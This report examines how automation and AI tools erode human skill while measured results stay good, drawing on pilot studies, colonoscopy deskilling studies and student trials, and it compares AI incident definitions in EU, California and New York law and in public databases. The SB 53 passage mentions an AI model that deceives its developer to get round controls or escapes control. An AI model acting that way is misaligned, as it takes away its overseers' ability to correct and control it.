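The second part tested the thinking that goes with flying by hand. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to the next point of the route. The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and introduced three instrument failures. In one, they blocked the probes, so every airspeed display was wrong in the same way. Casner and colleagues saw more frequent and more serious problems in this part than in the first. Casner told Inside Science why navigating without a map display is hard: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

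This matched an experiment published in 1971, in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, but they had forgotten much of the procedure. Airline pilots differ because they fly constantly, and Casner and colleagues thought their loss of skill might depend on how closely they follow what the automation is doing. They asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20 per cent of the pilots' thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7 per cent when they flew by hand without a flight director. The pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was on.

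A larger study suggests that manual skills can fade as well as cognitive ones. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, without a flight director, and measured how far they strayed from the correct path. Long-haul pilots strayed further than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or years since flight school.

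Both studies can be right. Casner and colleagues mostly checked whether pilots stayed within fixed limits, and a pilot can become less precise without crossing them. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the size of the error in a much larger group, so they were more likely to detect a small loss. Some of the gap might also come from aircraft size, because long-haul pilots generally fly larger aircraft.

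Together, the tests suggest that navigating without a computer and recognising instrument failures suffer most from disuse, while control of the aircraft becomes somewhat less precise. The decline is inferred from the gap between pilots' performance and a standard, other pilots' performance or their own with more automation, because no test measured the same pilots years apart. The tests also provide little evidence about stalls at cruising altitude.

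### Looking for trouble between crashes

Airlines have four regular ways of finding problems besides studying crashes and experiments. All four were in use when FAA officials could not say how often pilots flew by hand.

Flight-data monitoring uses the aircraft's own recordings of speed, height, control movements and autopilot status. Software searches these recordings for events such as an approach flown too fast. In principle, this is the best way to find out how much hand flying pilots do, and it could also show how precisely they do it. But it can measure manual skill only while a pilot is flying manually. Pilots mostly take over close to the ground, often when conditions are easy, so an airline could have years of good data on landings and almost none on hand flying at altitude. PARC/CAST noted that such sources usually record that something happened but not why.

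Confidential reports can help explain why pilots make mistakes. American pilots can file them with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, and many airlines have a similar programme. A pilot might report that he was confused after the autopilot disconnected, and no sensor would record his confusion. But PARC/CAST warned that voluntary reports can't be used to calculate how common a problem is. They are also a poor way to find fading skill, because a pilot has to notice it in himself. The 30 pilots who scored below the standard would probably not have reported that they were below it.

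In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), trained observers sit in the cockpit on a random sample of ordinary flights that nobody would otherwise investigate. This gives an airline a fair picture of its normal operations, and it can repeat the audit a few years later and compare. Pilots usually have the automation on, so observers mostly see assisted performance. Occasionally they also see a manoeuvre that crews seldom fly, such as a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. In the audits that PARC/CAST examined, crews whose approach was outside the limits for a safe landing usually landed anyway, and only about 3 per cent went around as they should have. In 98 per cent of those go-arounds, the crew exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

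Simulator checks come closest to a test of unaided ability, since airline pilots have to pass them regularly and examiners can simulate the failure of any system. But trainers told PARC/CAST that the hand-flown exercises were so familiar that they might not measure a pilot's underlying skill. The rules also allowed pilots to use automation for much of the check. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the risk of making a mistake while being graded. If examiners record only that a pilot passed, his skill can decline from excellent to barely adequate over ten years without any change in his file.

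All four could therefore miss a decline, although flight data and simulator checks could probably reveal one if airlines used them to look for it. Fear of lawsuits made this harder. Major American airlines planned to begin exchanging safety data on 22 January 1996 but did not, mainly because of legal concerns, according to the FAA team. Years later, PARC/CAST still could not get broad access to airlines' flight data and confidential reports. Some airlines had become reluctant to share reports after lawyers used them in a civil case following an accident. Airlines have since pooled much more data anonymously, but in 2013 it was available mainly to members of the scheme.

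### When accidents become rare

In *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001), the French safety researcher René Amalberti argued that a very safe industry eventually learns less from its accidents. While accidents are common, each one reveals a fault, and fixing the faults brings the accident rate down. Once disasters are rarer than about one in a million operations, the obvious faults have gone, and the remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of small problems, none of them dangerous alone. The next accident is then unlikely to resemble the last, and even incident reports become a poor guide to it.

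Airline flying has reached the stage he described. In the mid-1990s, according to the FAA team, the world's commercial jets had two to three accidents per million departures and made over 15 million departures annually, which works out at 30 to 45 accidents a year. For 2024, the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported 1.13 accidents per million flights, and seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights. The two sources count accidents differently, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Seven fatal accidents with assorted causes are too few for a regulator to learn much about how pilots in general recover from a stall.

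Two PARC/CAST findings support Amalberti. The group found that incidents did not reliably predict accidents of the same type, and that some accidents had no earlier incidents pointing to them. It also reported that historically low accident rates had made it very hard to justify the cost of new safety rules. As flying becomes safer, a regulator has fewer accidents to learn from and a weaker economic case for acting on other evidence.

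The loss of manual skill fits his argument less well. The two crashes of 2009 resembled each other. Other crews had already experienced the same probe failure as Air France 447, and the 1996 report had described pilots taking over at high altitude without enough practice. These warnings were available, but nobody was required to connect them.

### What aviation has besides crashes

The FAA's team described the weakness in hand flying in June 1996, but US airlines did not have to comply with the new training rule until March 2019. Besides stall training, the rule requires pilots to fly a departure and an arrival by hand, both in training and in front of an examiner, and to practise for lost airspeed readings. If recognition dates from the team's report, the correction delay was almost 23 years, more than twice the delay counted from the crashes. The deadline Congress set after Colgan 3407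 probably mattered a great deal, although nobody can say when the FAA would have finished the rule without it.

Aviation can also measure and correct a loss of skill after a crash because the means to do so already existed. Airlines know how many flights they operate, so an observer can sample flights at random and a regulator can calculate how often a problem occurs. Manual flying skill can be tested by checking whether a pilot stays within 300 feet of the assigned altitude, and a simulator can present the same failure to a hundred pilots. Pilots are licensed individually, so a new requirement reaches every one of them, and a pilot who cannot meet it has to stop flying passengers until he can.

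Simulator studies can measure the loss of manual skill without a crash, and at least one influenced the regulator. The FAA listed the study by Casner and his colleagues as related guidance for SAFO 17007, a safety alert issued less than three years after the study came out. The alert was advice, which can be issued faster than a rule, but airlines could ignore it.

Each country or region also has a regulator responsible for pilot training. When members of Congress wanted to know whether pilots could still fly by hand, they knew which agency to ask about, and auditors from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General could examine the FAA's records and require a written reply. The FAA agreed that it needed standards for judging whether pilots got enough manual practice, but said the new training rule already dealt with this. The Office of Inspector General was not satisfied,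 because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough. The office asked for an answer within 30 days and left the recommendation open.

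## Why people's declining skill does not show in their results

In a flight simulator, examiners can switch off the automation and see how well a pilot flies without it. Most employers have no equivalent test. They judge staff by how well they work with AI, which can stay level or improve while their ability to work without it gets worse.

### How results can improve while skill declines

Suppose an insurance office settles 1,000 claims a month, and an AI tool gets 95% of the claims it handles right. In the first year the tool handles 200 claims a month, and the staff get 80% of the other 800 right. Five years later the tool handles 900 a month, and the staff, who are out of practice, get only 60% of the other 100 right.

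The office's success rate is the average of the two, weighted by how much of the work each does:

success rate = (tool's share × tool's success rate) + (staff's share × unaided ability)

In the first year this gives 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 80% = 83%. Five years later it gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. The office makes half as many mistakes as before, 85 a month instead of 170, although its staff have become much worse at the job.

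| Situation | Tool's share | Unaided ability | Claims settled correctly, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 80% | 830 |
| Five years later | 90% | 60% | 915 |
| Five years later, if the staff had kept their skill | 90% | 80% | 935 |
| Five years later, if the staff had no skill left | 90% | 0% | 855 |
| Five years later, with the tool out of action | 0% | 60% | 600 |

The manager sees only the first two rows. The lost skill lowers the office's total by just 20 claims a month, because the staff now settle only 100. If they still settled 800, the same loss would lower it by 160. So as the office delegates more, the staff get less practice and their mistakes have less effect on the total. Even if they forgot the job completely, the office would do better than in its first year. The manager would discover the loss only if the tool stopped working and the staff had to settle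 every claim.

A more careful manager might record who settled each claim and see the staff's success rate fall to 60%. But an office would probably give the tool the routine claims and leave the difficult ones to people, so anyone would expect a lower rate on those hundred claims even if the staff were as skilled as ever.

If the staff also checked the tool's work, and caught half its errors in the first year but none five years later, the success rate would still rise from 83.5% to 91.5%. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) applied Bainbridge's argument to AI and concluded that this kind of decline is likely. They wrote that developers mostly judge their systems by speed, accuracy and throughput, none of which measures the supervisor.

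People can miss a tool's errors even before they have lost any skill. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers that included one business problem chosen to be beyond the AI's ability. Participants who used the AI were 19% less likely to solve that problem than those who worked alone.

### What else hides a decline

A good tool is seldom unavailable for long enough to reveal a decline in the staff's skill. Asking the staff may not reveal it either, because people can be poor judges of their own ability. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done when examining virtual patients.

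Standards can fall along with skill. A supervisor who trained before the tool arrived remembers what a competent beginner could do without it. Her successor has always had the tool, and he compares beginners with himself at their age. If each generation takes its own ability as normal, skill can decline a long way without anyone seeming to fall below the standard. Grading can also hide a decline. If a school gives an A to the top tenth of every year group, the share of As stays the same even if pupils know less than they used to.

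There is little direct evidence of such a drift between generations of AI users. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that something similar happens within one person. Someone who has watched an AI finish tasks in seconds may expect tasks to take less time, so that doing them himself feels harder than before. The paper offers this as a possible explanation of its results but does not test it.

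Like the delivery depot's later recruits, new entrants may never acquire the skill. Tsim and colleagues called this never-skilling, and used mis-skilling for learning a flawed version of a skill that passes for the real one. They described a junior hospital doctor whose AI-generated note had "flawless" structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it when asked. A supervisor who read only the note would have had no reason to question the doctor's understanding.

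Finally, to find out how a tool affects its users, researchers need to compare them with similar people who don't use it, and those people become scarce as adoption spreads. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% in the first survey to 96% in the last, when every participant used ChatGPT. Researchers could still take AI away from some of them for a while, but that would show how regular users cope without it, not how good they would have been if they had never used it.

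### Experienced workers without the tool

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some clinics now use AI software that marks possible growths on the picture. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had the software available on some days but not others.

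In the three months before the centres introduced the AI software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the figure for colonoscopies they did without the software was 22.4%. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reported that each of these doctors had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The decline was visible only because the centres continued to do some colonoscopies without AI, which provided unaided results to compare with the earlier ones.

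The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study included 19 doctors and compared 795 colonoscopies before the change with 648 after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Neither the doctors nor the patients were randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed, or the season may have affected the result. The Decoder added that the study covered only one AI system. The study also could not separate lost skill from lost attention. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that constant exposure to AI might make doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark a growth may look less carefully, which should be easier to correct than a lost ability.

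A larger study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then dropped to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group from before the software to after its removal.

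The Norwegian result is fairly informative about the experienced doctors. Their odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times their odds in the first, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes the adjusted Polish figure of 0.69. But the Polish figure has a wide interval of its own, and the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little chance to become dependent on it.

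The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also lasted more than two years, during which inexperienced doctors would normally improve, and that improvement could have offset a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who had worked on both studies, suggested another reason for the difference. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided results, the doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The loss of skill might therefore be temporary. If doctors recover quickly once they stop using the tool, a test given some time later would miss a weakness they had while using it.

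A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years, over more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors did not get worse at working without the AI software, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) called these findings reassuring. But all the doctors worked at a single centre, and the research team included developers of the software. Pedersen and colleagues pointed out that the doctors might have improved over three years anyway.

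Outside medicine, Lenharo described a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated accounting software, not AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they turned out to have forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a clearer case of deskilling than colonoscopy, because a lapse of attention doesn't make people forget a procedure. It also shows how long a loss of skill can go unnoticed, since this one was discovered only after the software was gone. Still, the study covered only one group of accountants and an older kind of tool.

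### Students and other learners

Researchers know more about people who are still learning. Most of these learners had no skill to lose, so studies of them are strictly about never-skilling, which means failing to develop a skill in the first place. But they clearly show how good results can hide a lack of skill.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, another used a guided tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, and a third had no AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the guided tutor than with no AI. When all the students then took an exam without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without it, while the guided tutor made no detectable difference to exam scores.

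A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the guided tutor first, the chatbot second and ordinary practice last. In the exam, students who had used the chatbot did worst, and the other two groups scored about the same. The trial covered one subject over one semester, used a model that is now old, and did not follow the students for years.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, found a similar gap among adults. Its researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task using unfamiliar programming tools, and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had just done. Lenharo reported average scores of 50% in the AI group and 67% in the other. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill an engineer needs to check an AI's work. The finished code would not have shown the difference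 between the groups. However, the trial was small and used a single task, and a quiz taken straight afterwards cannot show what the engineers would have learned over months on the job.

Liu and colleagues tested more people for less time, recruiting 1,222 online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Some participants solved problems with GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, in a sidebar, while others had no AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

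In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the other group solved 74%. Liu and colleagues realised that this comparison was unfair, because they had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and someone with AI could solve three without knowing any arithmetic. They repeated the experiment with a test that everyone took before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group at 71% and the other group at 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the other group 89%.

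How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for answers may have cared less to begin with.

People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The group without AI was warmed up from working through eleven or twelve problems, while many people in the AI group had been copying answers. The AI group also skipped more of the final problems, which carried no penalty, though in the second experiment that difference could have been chance. The experiments are therefore better evidence about effort and missed practice than about a lasting loss of skill, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether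 the effect would last even a few hours.

Some effects do last longer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a trial in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way.

### People who kept what they had gained

AI help does not always leave people less skilled. The guided tutor in Bastani's trial used the same model as the harmful chatbot but had different instructions, so the harm probably came from how the chatbot gave its help. The tutor more than doubled students' practice scores, but they learned no more than students who had no AI.

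The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), who studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained most. During occasional outages, agents kept some of their gains without the assistant. Inexperienced agents had apparently picked up habits that the assistant had learned from better colleagues.

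The outage in the insurance example exposed a loss of skill, but here it showed that the support agents had learned. Tsipursky noted that this evidence comes from one kind of work in one firm, and that what happens during outages is only suggestive evidence of what people retain in the long run. He suggested that support agents learn because they see how the customer reacts to a reply and can use that in the next conversation. A student who copies a solution gets no such feedback. No study has yet tested this explanation directly.

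Fan reviewed other trials with good results. In one, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 students took a supervised test without AI. Those who had previously had access to an AI assistant scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was largest among students who had asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had used it to write text lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant. In another trial, 968 adults practised responding to people with empathy, received comments from the AI on their attempts, and improved a great deal.

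In most of these cases, the people who benefited did the work themselves and used the AI for feedback or explanation. That rule is plausible, but these trials did not test it, because they randomised whether people got a tool, or which one, rather than how much thinking they did with it. Making people do more of the thinking can also fail. Fan described a trial of 329 students in which beginners given only reflection questions often did nothing with them, while students told directly what to change were much more likely to revise their work.

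### Supervised and unsupervised tests

Most of these studies are small and short. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with over four million students a year. The researchers could not see who used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back, but it is much harder to use a chatbot for a problem that requires moving points around on a graph.

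Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the time students spent on word problems and the time they spent on graph problems changed in roughly the same way. Over the next eleven quarters, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems, and high-school students' time fell by 31%. Ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use a chatbot, showed no detectable change.

Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. In unsupervised tests, they rose by 85%. For example, a student with a 60% chance of answering correctly would drop to about 53% in the supervised test and rise to about 74% in the unsupervised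 one. A college that looked only at unsupervised scores would have concluded that its applicants were getting better at word problems when they were getting worse.

This comes closest to demonstrating the hiding effect on a large scale, but the finding about knowledge rests on much less data than the finding about time. It uses 6,698 supervised answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The students whose study time fell were not the same students who took the placement test, so nobody can link a student's homework shortcuts to that student's wrong answers in the exam. Four of the five researchers also work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The method may soon stop working, because Rismanchian and colleagues warned that newer AI systems can read graphs and operate a web browser. Students will then be able to delegate graph problems too, and researchers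 will lose their comparison.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site that does not stop people from using AI, from 2018 to 2025. Two programmers there can produce equally good work although only one of them is learning. Users whose practice records suggested heavier reliance on AI generally improved more slowly. This did not hold for users who had qualified for one of two major international contests that ban AI. The study's explanation is that qualifying takes real skill, so the qualifiers are people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. The evidence is observational, and qualifiers may differ from other users in many other ways.

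### Is a lost skill easier to detect than one nobody learned?

Deskilling ought to be the easiest loss to detect, because a person's results can be compared with their earlier ones, as when an experienced doctor starts finding fewer adenomas. A beginner who never learned to find them has no earlier results, so her supervisor may assume that she is slow or that the job is hard.

This is right when the record measured unaided ability, the task and the standard have stayed the same, and the person still sometimes works without the tool. Colonoscopy meets these conditions reasonably well. Clinics were already counting what doctors found before the software arrived, and some clinics continued to do colonoscopies without it.

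Few jobs are like that. A law firm may know from a lawyer's promotion that she was good at legal research ten years ago, but it probably never gave her a test that it could now repeat. If the firm first tests its lawyers after they have started using AI, it will record their reduced ability as the baseline.

Never-skilling has been at least as easy to find as deskilling. A student who never learned a topic has no past score, but researchers can compare her with another student who took the same exam, or with earlier students who answered the same questions. The strongest studies are about students, probably because schools and colleges regularly test people without help and employers seldom do. This advantage will disappear if exams begin to allow AI, or if examiners change the questions every year without keeping the difficulty constant.

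### From small groups to a society

Fan concluded that no finding so far supports a claim that AI is, or is not, weakening skills across a whole population. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, which show what tasks people use AI for but not whether they could do those tasks without it. Experiments measure what people can do without AI, but they rarely have more than about a thousand participants.

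Short duration is an even greater limitation than small numbers. Most experiments last from a few minutes to a semester, while a society's dependence on AI would develop over decades. Few studies follow the same people for years. Hümmer and colleagues' surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants and no comparison group, and the researchers said that six months was too short to show long-term effects on skills.

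A profession can keep an ability that most of its members have lost, as long as enough people still practise it and can teach the others. A profession that loses an ability through retirement, as the delivery depot did, loses it slowly. If careers last 40 years, people who joined in the past ten years make up about a quarter of the profession. Suppose these newcomers score 60% on an unaided task and their older colleagues score 80%. The profession's average would have fallen by five points over the decade, or half a point a year, and its most senior members would be as good as ever.

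The evidence that AI harms people's skills is currently stronger for learners than for experienced workers. Several randomised trials found that students who could get answers from a chatbot learned less, and placement tests suggest that something similar is happening outside experiments. The exceptions mostly involve tools or habits that left the thinking to the student. These findings give reason to worry about whether the next generation of experts will learn the job. The available studies don't show that present experts are losing their skills, since one colonoscopy study found a decline but two did not, and the accountants had used a different technology.

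## Who investigates harm from AI, and what counts as an incident

Suppose a health authority reviews the records of every hospital in its region and finds that doctors detect fewer lesions without AI than they did five years ago. The Polish colonoscopy study reported a similar decline at four centres. In the hypothetical region, the software works as its maker intended, and doctors use it for most examinations. Nobody can identify a patient who has been harmed. The authority writes up its findings and looks for someone to investigate them.

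The law specifies in advance who investigates an airliner crash. Legislators and researchers have written several definitions of an AI incident, which determine what companies must report and what public databases record. The authority's report does not meet most of these definitions, in one case because of a single word.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents". Under Article 3(49), quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting (2025), an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it causes one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or "indirectly". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists these as death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical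 infrastructure, infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" helps the health authority. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the draft guidance accepts an indirect link, such as when an AI system analyses medical data incorrectly. But the AI software in the hospitals analysed everything correctly, so there was no malfunction, and it is hard to identify an incident either. The definition also refers to "a person's health", and the authority has only a falling rate. If a doctor missed a cancer on a day when the software was unavailable, a particular person would have been seriously harmed, but the AI system would not have been running.

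The reporting duty in Article 73 is also limited for medical devices, which normally include software that detects lesions. The European Commission's *Article 73* shows that companies need to report only infringements of fundamental rights for these devices. Medical device law has its own system for reporting harm to health. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the draft guidance counts only significant, large-scale interference with rights in the EU's Charter. A modest fall in doctors' unaided ability is unlikely to qualify.

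If the report did somehow qualify, the software's provider would investigate. Article 73 requires the provider to examine the incident and the AI system, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the national authority, and inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. A similar arrangement in aviation would have had Airbus lead the inquiry into Air France 447, with a regulator monitoring it. The provider of the lesion software could examine its product and correctly conclude that nothing was wrong with it. It probably wouldn't know what doctors found when they worked without the software, so it might never learn that there was anything to report.

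The reporting duty also has little practical effect yet. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission's guidance is also late. It was due by 2 August 2025 under Article 73, but the Commission published only a draft that September, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 amendments.

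Doctors might instead have lost their skill by relying on a general chatbot. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* describes a separate duty for the companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty also applies to incidents, so a gradual decline in skill would raise much the same difficulty.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Cal OES (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Lesion software almost certainly falls far below that threshold, so the authority's report would not qualify. It would not qualify even if the doctors had been relying on a frontier model.

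AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the Act in a collection of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

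A risk counts as catastrophic only if a "single incident" could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If 60 patients died of cancers that out-of-practice doctors had missed, their deaths would not meet this definition, because they would not come from a single incident and the model would have done none of those things.

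Published accounts of SB 53 differ because the Act defines a critical safety incident twice. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote that theft of a model's weights counts if it leads to "death, bodily injury, or property damage". But property damage appears only in the part of the Act that protects whistleblowers. The definition that governs reporting is narrower and requires death or bodily injury.

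Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports, but the office doesn't have to review them. The Act does not require the office to establish the cause of any particular incident or publish findings about it, which the NTSB does after a crash. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must publish an anonymised summary each year, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

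New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version applied to incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. Sidhu and colleagues found that the final version adopts California's definition. The same wording would therefore exclude the hospital report in New York.

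### Three definitions with no legal force

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, wrote the definition that fits best. *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to harm. A long decline in skill is a circumstance, even if it is not an event. The definition includes harm from the use of AI that works properly, and harm to the health of "groups of people". The authority would still have to show that patients had been harmed. If it could show only that they might be, the decline would be closer to what the OECD calls an AI hazard, where the harm is potential.

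Nobody has to report anything under this definition. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects cases from the news, so it would include the decline only if a news outlet reported it.

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors maintain, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. An allegation is enough, so the authority would not need proof, but it would have difficulty identifying an event. An editor might accept a newspaper story about the region's doctors, since the guidance requires only a plausible argument that harm occurred. However, the database groups news reports by event, so the editor would still have to choose a particular event.

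AIAAIC, another public repository, requires an incident to be a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The word "sudden" excludes a gradual loss of skill, though the rest of the definition would fit reasonably well because it covers a loss that potentially causes harm.

| Definition | Would the hospital report qualify? | Words that decide it | Who would handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
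| EU AI Act | No | "incident or malfunctioning", "a person's health" | The software's provider, with a national authority |
| California's SB 53 | No | "frontier model", "single incident" | The Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | As in California | State authorities, from 2027 |
| OECD | As a hazard, or as an incident if patients suffered | "circumstance", "groups of people" | Nobody, though its monitor might list it |
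| AI Incident Database | Perhaps | "event" | Volunteer editors |
| AIAAIC | No | "sudden" | The repository's editors |

### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined its 962 incidents and the 4,743 media reports attached to them. They accepted a common criticism that media reports rarely give enough detail about a failure for other developers to avoid repeating it. AI databases lack the specialist investigators whose work goes into aviation databases.

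The database's editors tried to fill the gap by asking developers and users of the systems to respond publicly, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then have received a response. Richards and colleagues described one case from which researchers learned a great deal, the first pedestrian death in a crash with an autonomous vehicle. A researcher identified 24 sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the organisation behind it. He could do this because the death was a transport accident, so official bodies had investigated it and published their reports.

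Loss of skill hardly appears in these records. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched two trackers for harm to workers. In the OECD's monitor, he found 600 American incidents from January 2023 to August 2024 that listed workers among the people affected. The monitor marked 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents. In the AI Incident Database, he classed 57 of 721 incidents as concerning AI's effects on labour and sorted them using 33 labels, which included overwork, physical harm and job performance assessment but not loss of skill.

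The absence may partly reflect how Ledford searched. He used terms such as "hiring", "firing", "scheduling" and "worker death", and a story about doctors who are out of practice might contain none of them. He also left out harms that had not yet happened. Both trackers also depend on what journalists choose to cover. Ledford thought the OECD's monitor might overrepresent entertainment, after the Hollywood strikes drew attention to AI. He concluded that the trackers were not detailed or reliable enough to support policy for protecting workers.

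### A test on ten cases

Gomez and colleagues asked whether better rules would catch incidents that existing laws miss. They built a framework of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor first checks that AI was a cause and that no legal exclusion applies, such as one for military use. The assessor immediately escalates a few kinds of incident to the highest level, such as AI help with a biological weapon. For the rest, the assessor considers whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it does permanent damage that affects other countries, and whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness.

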